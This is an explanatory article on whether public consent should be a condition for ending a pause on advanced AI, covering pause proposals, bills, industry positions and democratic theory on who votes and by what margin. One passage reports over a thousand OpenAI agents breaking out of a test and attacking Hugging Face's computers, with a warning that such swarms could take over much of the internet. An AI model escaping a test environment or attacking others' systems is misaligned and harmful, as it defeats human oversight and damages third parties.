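# Democratic consent as a condition for resuming AI development

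## What the pause proposals require before development resumes

Democratic consent, as a condition for resuming AI development, is the idea that a halt to advanced AI should end only once the public has agreed to end it. Such a halt, called a moratorium or pause, applies to a defined kind of AI development and includes some way of ending it. The exit condition is whatever must be true before governments or companies relax or lift the halt. Campaigners, researchers and legislators have proposed several moratoria since 2023, and their exit conditions differ considerably. The best-known proposal to include public agreement as an exit condition is the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

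Signatories of the one-sentence Statement want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep the work safe and under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The Institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first signatories, a politically mixed group that included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and five Nobel laureates. Tens of thousands of people had signed by the end of the year. The Institute released a US opinion poll alongside the Statement as evidence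 that public buy-in was missing.

Almost everything about the consent condition remains open. The public could mean Americans, the citizens of every country with a leading laboratory, or everyone alive. There is no set level of support at which consent counts as given. Nobody is responsible for putting the question to the public or announcing the answer, and there is no rule for what happens if the test is never held or the result is unclear. The safety condition requires a consensus among scientists, but no existing body certifies one. The prohibition may not end before both conditions hold, but nothing obliges anyone to lift it once they do. People who want a pause that can end and people who would be content with a permanent one can therefore sign the same sentence. People disagree about whether that vagueness weakens the proposal.

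The proposal's signatories differ in whether they stress safety or public consent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, which leaves out the public. Bengio wanted the public to have a much stronger say. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, complained that no AI developer had asked humanity for permission.

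### Exit terms in the other proposals

The simplest condition for resuming development is that a set period has passed. In March 2023 the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but it set no test for resuming after that. More than a thousand business leaders, scientists and AI researchers signed it, including Elon Musk. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that covered all the key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The leading laboratories did not pause their training.

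In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, judged that that idea had made little sense at the time. He objected that nobody could say what the extra months were for. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very effectively, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later models. This is a fair criticism of any pause whose end depends only on a date, because the time can run out with nothing learned.

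The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California that has long warned of extinction from AI, drafted a halt with no fixed length. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition of states under American and Chinese leadership. It would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses, a quantity that specialists count in FLOP:

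- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is forbidden. Many near-frontier models of 2025 were only slightly above this line.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs the coalition's approval and works under its monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, training is free.

The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these would let a developer get more capability out of the same computation. The halt would last until the world has developed and put in place proper measures against the risks, which the researchers think could take decades. Their paper quotes both conditions of the 2025 Statement and describes how the Statement's prohibition might work in practice, but its abstract and introduction describe the end of the halt in terms of safety alone. An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and its members could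 change the FLOP limits after the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues kept the number of decision-makers small so that the agreement could adapt quickly, but this would also allow two governments to loosen the halt between them.

In the United States Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has backed two bills that set different conditions for ending a halt. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the earlier one in March 2026. The draft text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction and upgrading of large AI data centers until Congress passed one or more laws ensuring that the federal government approves AI products before release, that workers share in the economic gains, and that new data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. One of those laws would also have to state expressly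 that the moratorium is over. Otherwise, the moratorium would continue even if Congress had met every other condition.

The data center bill includes a limited form of public consent, because one of the aims that the later laws must secure is that affected communities have the power to approve or reject each data center. But a town that accepts a data center has not agreed to the models that someone will train inside it. The aims also do not bind future Congresses, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them, although the list would make such a repeal embarrassing.

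Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the more recent bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026. It would make superintelligence permanently illegal, with prison terms of up to 20 years and what the sponsors call a corporate death penalty for companies. Other advanced AI development would stop only until a new federal regulator was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then submit plans before developing a system and seek final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

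The scope of the permanent ban depends on how superintelligence is defined. The definition in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is a much less demanding threshold than the Future of Life Institute's, which is outperforming all humans. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, the company's president said it might already qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at the human level. A regulator could plausibly find that the permanent ban, which only repeal could end, already applied to products on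 the market.

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders said, "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future." Under the bill as he and Casar summarise it, the people would do this only through their representatives. Congress would create the regulator, and the regulator's rules would end the pause.

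The bill has not become law. It had no number when the sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, and the Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on far narrower rules. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, which favours an enforceable deal between Washington and Beijing, praised the sponsors but did not support the ban and asked for a more measured approach. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

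### Which exits already have a procedure

The proposals set four kinds of condition for ending a pause. The 2023 letter sets a date, the draft treaty requires an expert judgement that development is safe, and the data center bill requires a legislative act. The Statement requires both an expert judgement of safety and public consent. The Sanders–Casar pause is closest to requiring an expert judgement, but it ends once a regulator has rules in place, and a regulator can have rules without having found anything safe.

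Three of the four conditions could rely on existing procedures. A fixed end date requires only a calendar. Governments routinely ask expert bodies whether a drug or a nuclear reactor is safe enough to license, and a safety finding, the separate expert judgement on whether AI development can go ahead safely, would be a harder version of the same task. Congress has rules for passing and repealing laws. Few such procedures exist for public consent. The United States has no national referendum, no agency is responsible for certifying that the public agrees with something, and a worldwide prohibition has no electorate. Somebody would have to design a public consent test, a procedure that decides whether the public part of an exit condition is met.

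One objection is that elections already provide public consent. On this view, if Congress votes to resume, the public has consented as it consents to taxes and wars, and a separate test only adds delay. This is a respectable position for a purely American moratorium, and the votes are easy to count. But it reduces "strong public buy-in" to whatever a bare majority of legislators will pass, which is surely less than the signatories of the Statement had in mind. It also does not work for an international halt, because one of the two governments in charge would be China's, which is not chosen in competitive national elections.

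### Where the laboratories and the White House stand

The public argument in late 2026 has mostly been about whether to slow down at all. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the means to pace development. In September, Amodei published an essay giving two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The second was that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, a swarm that was as badly behaved but more capable might be able to take over much of the internet.

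Amodei's proposal would slow AI development, but much less than a pause would. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then need government help to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei stated that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His democratic argument for pacing was that society must have a say in how people use the technology and needs time to deliberate, but none of the three steps gives the public a decision to make. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with the call.

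President Trump turned it down within two days. He told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible, but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not come about. At the United Nations later that month, he repeated his opposition to what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. On 29 September, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation, with "four layers of controls and auditing" and a vague mention of future laws. Trump called it morally binding, while Amodei, who signed it, said it was only a start.

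At the start of October, Trump was still rejecting calls to work with Beijing on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But his administration had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents by the end of November, when Amodei welcomed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei also proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, and promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the original plan to braking from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that braking to 85 would have been a more accurate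 comparison.

### The case against a pause

The White House and Anthropic agree on very little about AI, but both make the main argument against a pause, that others would continue. Trump describes AI development as a race that America is winning. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Supporters of a halt accept many of the facts behind this argument. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimate that a deal between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years.

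They conclude that the halt must be global. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, instead proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. So the race argument is strong against a long pause by one country but much weaker against a verified international one, which neither the White House nor Congress is close to offering. The race argument also affects the conditions for resuming, since under Lifland's plan development could restart because of what a rival was doing, without a safety finding or public consent.

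Delay also harms people whom AI would have helped. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of an illness for which a cure arrived a few years later. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful capabilities, although people could go on using existing AI. The Future of Life Institute replies that narrower tools can deliver the medicine without superintelligence, but nobody yet knows how much of the benefit those tools could provide. The harm grows with the length of the pause, so this objection is strongest against exit conditions that could stay unmet for years, such as a consent condition with no procedure for meeting it.

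Opponents of a pause also doubt that stopping is the way to make AI safe. Amodei thinks today's models are worth studying in a way that those of 2023 were not, and that an extra year or two of careful work could greatly reduce the danger. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Lifland thinks many years are needed, and that no one is a year or two from knowing how to control a superintelligent system. A public vote could not settle this disagreement, because it is about a technical forecast.

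The last objection concerns motives. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that the president and his allies regard the warnings as overblown or self-serving, and some critics of the industry also see talk of doom as advertising. Self-interest is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. The objection works better as an argument about who should decide. Dave Karpf, a long-standing critic of technology executives' manifestos, notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the man proposing the new speed runs the leading company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself.

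### Three standards for a public consent test

Letting the public decide answers Karpf's objection only if the procedure is good, and a procedure can fail in three ways.

A decision is legitimate if people, including those who lose, have good reason to accept it. A vote to resume training is legitimate if a citizen who wanted the pause to continue can see that the organisers gave both sides a fair hearing and counted every vote equally.

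A test's manipulation resistance is how hard it is for an interested party to change the result without changing what people would think on reflection. It is low if an AI company can turn a narrow no into a yes by persuading the organisers to reword the question.

Speed here means how long it takes to get from the decision to consult the public to an answer that a government can act on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if a country paused alone, its nearest rival would need only six months to catch up. If that is right, a test that takes a year is too slow for that country.

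## Deciding who must agree, to what question and by what margin

Anyone who writes a public consent test has to decide what to ask, whom to ask and how much agreement is enough before choosing how to consult people. These choices affect one another. People who would accept a one-in-a-million risk of disaster might refuse a one-in-a-thousand risk, and a level of support that one country could reach may be unattainable for ten.

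### What experts can find and what citizens can judge

"Should AI development resume?" is a question about both facts and values. Experts can try to find out how likely a system is to cause a given harm, but their training does not qualify them to decide whether everyone else should accept that risk, who should benefit from taking it or who should control the result.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, draws a similar line for citizens' assemblies, whose members are picked by lottery, hear evidence and make recommendations. Xiyue would use them to state what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate played the first of these roles when it turned a national emissions target into policies and debated who should carry the burden. Assemblies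 are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. Officials have to act quickly in an emergency, but an assembly could set limits on their powers in advance. Xiyue cites no trial of this arrangement with AI, but regulators of other dangerous technologies have long separated deciding how much risk is acceptable from measuring it.

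Risk managers set acceptable levels of risk at the planning stage, before anyone assesses a particular system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

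AI has nothing comparable. Companies mostly define capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, without saying what probability of harm they would accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the safety policies of 12 companies and found that none documented a process for deciding how much risk to tolerate. Almost none committed to seeking outside guidance or public input on that decision. OpenAI's policy, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or badly injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but it was unclear what probability of such harm the company would find unacceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) assigns the choice of how much risk to tolerate, in principle, to regulators working through democratically legitimate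 processes.

These practices suggest an order for the steps. While the moratorium is in force, the public, or a regulator answerable to the public, should set the acceptable level of risk. Experts should then make the safety finding by comparing the risk they measure with that level. The question of whether to resume should go to the public only after that finding. If officials set the acceptable level after the experts had measured the risk, they could choose a level to fit the result. If they asked for consent before the safety finding, people would be agreeing to a risk of unknown size.

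Asking too early could also record the wrong answer. In a US poll, the Future of Life Institute (2025) counted people as not "bought in" to expert-level AI if they thought nobody should ever develop it, or that developers should first confirm they could control it and make it safe. A majority fell into this group, and just under one in ten were bought in. A vote held before the safety finding would count both views as a no, although some people who wanted safety confirmed first would say yes afterwards.

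Putting experts first raises two difficulties. First, their finding contains value judgements, starting with what to compare a new system against. Ziosi and colleagues describe how developers often report marginal risk, the extra risk over some baseline, and choose different baselines, such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. Each new system can then appear to add little risk while the total keeps rising. An exit condition should therefore state the acceptable level of risk in absolute terms. Second, the experts may never agree, in which case a few dissenting scientists could hold up a decision that most citizens want to make. Setting a deadline for the experts' report and defining what counts as agreement among them would limit the dissenters' power to delay the decision but not remove it.

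### Whose agreement counts

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, identifies an early form of it in the Roman private law maxim "what touches all must be approved by all". Applied to superintelligence, the principle leads to a worldwide electorate, since people who fear extinction and people who expect cures for most diseases agree that the effects would cross borders.

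In *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2024) explains why electorates are normally much smaller. People who lived near one another used to have the most frequent, deep, wide-ranging and certain dealings, so it made sense for them to decide things together. Proximity was only a stand-in for those dealings, and it has become a poor one now that states routinely affect people far away. Goodin adds that outsiders could vote only on the kinds of law that affect them, much as federal systems divide powers. A Kenyan could then vote on whether American laboratories resume training superintelligence, but not on American taxes.

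A narrower alternative, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to the people a law binds. For an international moratorium, this would mean the citizens of the states that signed. The principle fits the start of a moratorium better than its end, because lifting the moratorium frees developers from a rule, and the people this endangers may live in countries that never signed.

One objection to the all-affected principle comes from F. G. Whelan, whom *Future People, the All Affected Principle* quotes. Whelan argued that democracy is a way for a group to make decisions and so cannot settle who belongs to the group, because any vote on who should vote would first require deciding who votes on that. The drafters of an AI treaty must therefore decide for themselves who counts as the public and defend their choice with arguments.

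Valentini (2024) points out in *Who Should Decide?* that being affected by a decision often does not entitle people to a vote on it. Rejected suitors have no say in whom someone marries, and job candidates do not sit on the hiring committee. In many cases the people in charge should consider others' interests without letting them decide. The marriage example has little relevance to AI development, because people have a right to choose their own spouse, while no company has a similar right to expose strangers to a risk of death. But Valentini is still right that who should vote depends on the values at stake and on what is feasible.

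Equal votes are also hard to justify from interests alone, as *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues, because people's interests in a decision are unequal. Someone with an incurable illness could lose far more from a long pause than a healthy person of the same age. Some of those affected cannot take part. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, mentions future generations, who would need proxies.

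*Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* argues that the common objections to the principle all amount to calling it unworkable, and defends it as a statement of who ought to be included rather than a plan for organising politics. Workability matters a great deal for a consent test, though, because creating a world electoral roll and an authority to run the vote would probably take years.

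A single country can consult its people much faster, and its agreement is enough to lift a purely domestic moratorium. But Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population, and their tolerance for risk is weak evidence of anyone else's. One reason, given in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford to repair may be a catastrophe in a poorer one.

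Consulting all the signatory states is a reasonable compromise, provided that the treaty says how to combine their answers. If the drafters added up the votes of the United States and China, Chinese voters would outnumber American ones by about four to one. Switzerland and Australia deal with a milder form of this problem by requiring a double majority for constitutional changes, meaning a majority of votes nationally and a majority in most of the cantons or states. A treaty could likewise require a majority of everyone consulted and a majority in most member countries.

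### Consent where people cannot refuse

A yes vote is evidence of consent only if people could have voted no, and campaigned for a no vote, without suffering for it. If Beijing held a referendum on resuming AI development and announced 95% support, outsiders would learn what the government wanted but almost nothing about what Chinese people thought. A surprising no vote would be equally hard to interpret.

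An authoritarian government's judgement is a poor substitute for the public's. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites the risk analyst Chauncey Starr's view that autocratic powers and military organisations decide how much risk to accept largely to preserve the regime, whereas democracies also weigh the risks to individuals.

Treaty drafters have no good option for China. Leaving it out of the count would exclude about 1.4 billion people. Requiring a free vote there would let the Chinese government block resumption by never holding the vote, or give it a reason to stage a sham vote. The workable choice is to accept a government's signature, as ordinary treaties do, and call it state consent instead of public consent. The exit condition could require public consent wherever independent observers confirm that people are free to oppose resuming, and state consent elsewhere.

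This arrangement would constrain democracies more than autocracies. American voters could block a resumption that their government wanted, while Chinese citizens could not. To stop Beijing from gaining a head start, the treaty could keep the halt in force for every member until all the required consents are in. But an autocratic government's consent would still not be its public's consent, so nobody could truthfully say that humanity had agreed.

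### How much agreement is enough

"Strong public buy-in" could mean any of several rules, which give very different powers to the people who want the pause to continue.

| Rule | When the pause may end | Who can keep it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Everyone agrees | Any one person |
| Supermajority of 60% | At least 60% of voters say yes | Just over 40% of voters |
| Simple majority | More than half of voters say yes | Half of voters |
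| Absence of strong objection | Strong opposition stays below a set limit | A minority that reaches the limit |
| Agreement that the procedure was fair | Only in combination with another rule | People who reject the procedure, if the clause lets them |

Unanimity is impossible in any large population. *Counting the Many*, by Schwartzberg, traces supermajorities to attempts to avoid requiring it, including in papal elections, where insisting on complete agreement could lead to coercion or deadlock. A rule that requires only the absence of strong objection is much easier to satisfy. In Denmark, for example, voters can reject certain bills in a referendum only if a majority votes against and that majority includes at least 30% of the electorate. This works when an elected parliament has already passed the bill. It would be a weak rule for ending a moratorium, because it would count people who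 had never heard of the question as content.

Agreement that the procedure was fair is valuable because even people who voted against resuming and lost can give it. But it cannot determine whether development resumes, and if the clause also required it, people who expected to lose would have a reason to call any procedure unfair.

The political scientists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer describe a slightly different kind of agreement, which they call meta-consensus. Their paper *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006) starts from three things on which people may agree: the values that matter most, the likely effects of a policy, and what to do. Each has a less demanding counterpart. Opponents may accept that a value they rank lower is legitimate, that a belief they do not share is credible, or that they are arguing about the right set of options.

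Their example of deep disagreement is a series of meetings in Colorado on HIV policy, which included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. Neither side changed the other's values, but they agreed in writing that prevention methods had to suit communities with a range of moral views, and each then consented to measures it still found objectionable. On AI, supporters of a pause would have to accept that wanting earlier cures is a legitimate reason to resume, and opponents would have to accept that a fear of catastrophe is credible. Such an agreement would not settle whether to resume, so it is better used as a check on the debate before a vote. This fits the view in *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) that good deliberation ideally produces meta-consensus.

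The rule must also specify what the percentage is a percentage of. If a country requires 60% of the votes cast and half the electorate turns out, 30% of the electorate can end the pause. A minimum turnout can prevent this, but it can also reward opponents for staying at home. Suppose a vote is valid only if half the electorate takes part, and 45% of the electorate want to resume development while 10% do not. If everyone with a view votes, turnout is 55% and the proposal passes easily. If the opponents stay at home, turnout falls to 45% and the proposal fails. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommends against turnout minimums because they treat abstention as a no vote.

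### Whether irreversible harm justifies a supermajority

Under a 60% rule, a proposal to resume needs three yes votes for every two no votes, so each opponent counts for as much as one and a half supporters. Such a rule gives up what Przeworski (2009), in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations*, calls neutrality, which means favouring no option in advance. Simple majority is the only neutral rule that also counts voters equally, responds to their votes and always produces a decision.

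Supermajority rules favour the status quo. A 60% threshold for starting a moratorium protects AI companies, while the same threshold for ending one protects the pause. If a country entered a moratorium by a narrow vote in its legislature but needed 60% of the public to vote to end it, people who had opposed it from the start would have a fair complaint.

This bias can decide the result. In 2005 voters in British Columbia voted on a new electoral system proposed by a citizens' assembly. It won a majority in 77 of 79 districts and 57.7% of the vote overall, but failed because the government had set the threshold at 60%. Schwartzberg thinks the reform's supporters had good reason to object. In her view, equal respect for citizens' judgement makes simple majority the proper default, and raising the threshold is a crude measure that also helps powerful minorities block change.

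She allows exceptions where one kind of mistake is worse than another, as in jury trials. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* similarly argues that favouring one outcome is permissible but needs a justification. In the case of AI, the obvious justification is irreversible harm. *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums* (Qvortrup and Trueblood, 2023) gives the fullest version of the argument, but only for binding votes on constitutional questions. Voters who regret an election can reverse much of it at the next one, whereas a referendum on secession may be final and gives the losing side nothing. Requiring broader support gives the losers more reason to accept the result.

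Qvortrup and Trueblood also argue that such rules don't block everything. Voters defeated 228 of the 413 Swiss referendums held between 1866 and 2015, but only nine failed because of the double-majority rule. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since governments may avoid holding votes they expect to lose, and a majority of cantons is often easier to win than 60% of voters. Their warning about unclear thresholds is more useful. Canadian politicians argued bitterly over what size of majority would entitle Quebec to secede, and a similar dispute after a vote on AI could discredit the whole test.

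The argument that irreversible decisions should require a supermajority applies only partly to AI. If people lost control of a superintelligent system, no later vote could restore control. But a government could let development resume in stages and stop it again, provided the earlier stages stayed safely below the dangerous level. A decision to allow somewhat larger training runs under inspection is much easier to reverse, so a supermajority is harder to justify for it.

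A pause can also do permanent harm. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because people alive now will die of ageing and disease while they wait. His models include only existing people, and on many assumptions accepting even a high chance of catastrophe is the better choice in them. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of argument for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances. Unlike a patient who accepts the risk of surgery personally, voters who chose to proceed would also impose the risk on everyone who voted no and on people who could not vote.

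A mistaken vote against resuming AI development can be corrected at the next vote, though lives would be lost in the meantime, whereas a mistaken vote to resume could remove the chance of another vote. This supports a higher threshold for resuming if votes are held regularly. The case is weaker if the next vote is ten years away or if a rival that never paused is about to take the lead.

If the danger is serious enough to let just over 40% of voters keep a moratorium in place, as a 60% threshold for ending it would, it seems serious enough to let just over 40% begin one. Przeworski observes that a rule could protect a favoured option whether or not it was the status quo, although he knows of no examples. Supporters of a supermajority who would not let a minority begin a moratorium are relying partly on the status quo, and would need a separate reason for protecting it.

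Schwartzberg prefers to slow majorities down, for instance by requiring a second majority vote after an interval. Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, objects that this also favours the status quo, as supermajority rules do. He is right, but a lasting majority of 55% would eventually end the pause under a two-vote rule, which it could not do under a 60% rule.

### Whether a legislature's vote is already consent

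Many people would leave the whole matter to elected representatives. In the United States, safety thresholds have mostly come from deliberation among elected officials, regulators and experts. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* notes that this was true even of nuclear systems during the Cold War. Legislators can question witnesses, amend a proposal and bargain with its opponents, none of which a voter can do with a yes-or-no ballot.

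Przeworski shows that when a legislature's two chambers have different mixes of supporters, passing a bill through both takes the support of more than half of their combined members. In one analysis he cites, a bill from the US House of Representatives needed the support of about four-fifths of the House before the Senate would pass it. A president's veto adds another obstacle. These obstacles make existing law harder to change, so they would prolong a moratorium that stays in force until Congress repeals it and help to end one that expires unless Congress renews it.

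A vote in a legislature can be hard to win and still show little about public opinion on AI. Where the candidate with the most votes takes each seat, about a quarter of voters can in theory elect a majority by narrowly winning just over half of the districts. People also choose representatives on many issues, so a voter who cares most about health care may help elect someone they disagree with about superintelligence. Voters' main remedy for a bad law is to vote out the legislators who passed it, but that may come too late if the law permits something irreversible.

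An elected legislature can therefore give lawful democratic authority to resume, and that may well be enough for reversible steps within one country. But its approval does not by itself show that public support is strong. If the drafters of a moratorium want only the legislature's approval, they should write that into the exit condition and leave out the promise of public buy-in.

### What chance does to a threshold

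If officials measure support by polling a sample, a proposal can pass by chance even when true support is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a poll questions 1,000 randomly chosen people. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000, or about 1.55 percentage points. The usual margin of error is roughly twice that, or about 3 points either way.

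If true support is 57%, a single poll will reach the 60% threshold by chance about 2.8% of the time. That may be an acceptable error for a poll held once, but a government that wants to resume development could raise its chances by polling repeatedly. If it polls every month and may end the pause after any success, the chance that at least one of twelve independent polls passes is 1 − 0.972¹², or about 29%, even if nobody changes their mind or cheats.

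Requiring two successful polls in a row cuts the chance of a false pass during the year to less than 1%, but it also makes it harder for a true majority of the required size to pass. If support is really 61%, a single poll falls short about a quarter of the time, and at least one poll in a given pair falls short more than 40% of the time. Drafters could fix the number and dates of the polls in advance, or use a full vote, which has no sampling error.

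Requiring many countries to agree creates the opposite problem. If ten countries each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If eight of the ten are enough, the chance rises to about 68%. In practice their decisions would not be independent, because a serious accident or a convincing safety finding would move opinion in many countries at once, which makes complete agreement more likely than 11%. But requiring all ten would also give governments a reason to hold out, since the last one to agree could demand major concessions.

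## Measuring consent with opinion polls and deliberative polls

An opinion poll is the cheapest way to test public consent. A polling company can question a thousand people in a few days and report a percentage that officials can compare with a threshold. Campaigners already treat polls as verdicts on AI. After the November 2026 midterm elections, the AI researcher and pause advocate David Krueger wrote in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that Americans across the political spectrum favoured a pause and that Congress had a duty to produce one.

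### What Americans have told pollsters

The consulting firm Bryson Gillette polled 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute released the poll with the Statement on Superintelligence. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

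The Future of Life Institute's best-known figure, 64%, combines two groups. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Only 5% wanted developers to go ahead as quickly as possible. The Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% also supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, so people citing the 64% figure may mean either of two results from the same poll.

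By late 2026, mainstream pollsters were asking about the speed of AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from that year, run by news organisations, a university and a research centre, with margins of error between 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points.

| Pollster and dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
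| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development" | 12% stop, 43% slow down (55% together) |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence is moving too quickly" in the US, or too slowly, or at a speed that is about right | 59% too quickly |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is "developing too fast, not developing fast enough" or about right | 64% too fast |
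| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether companies "should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", slow down until then, keep the current pace or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down (77% together) |

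Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill, and 68% supported it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). The result came out a week after the sponsors announced the bill.

### How wording and sponsors change the figure

Quinnipiac and CBS News offered people nearly the same four choices about a week apart, yet their totals for stopping or slowing down differ by 22 points. The margin of error on that difference is only a little over 4 points, so chance cannot explain it. The phrase "until their safety can be evaluated", which Quinnipiac attached to both cautious choices, probably explains part of the gap, because it gave people a reason for stopping and implied that the stop would be temporary. The two pollsters also recruit people differently, and AI was in the news throughout,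 so wording may not account for the whole gap.

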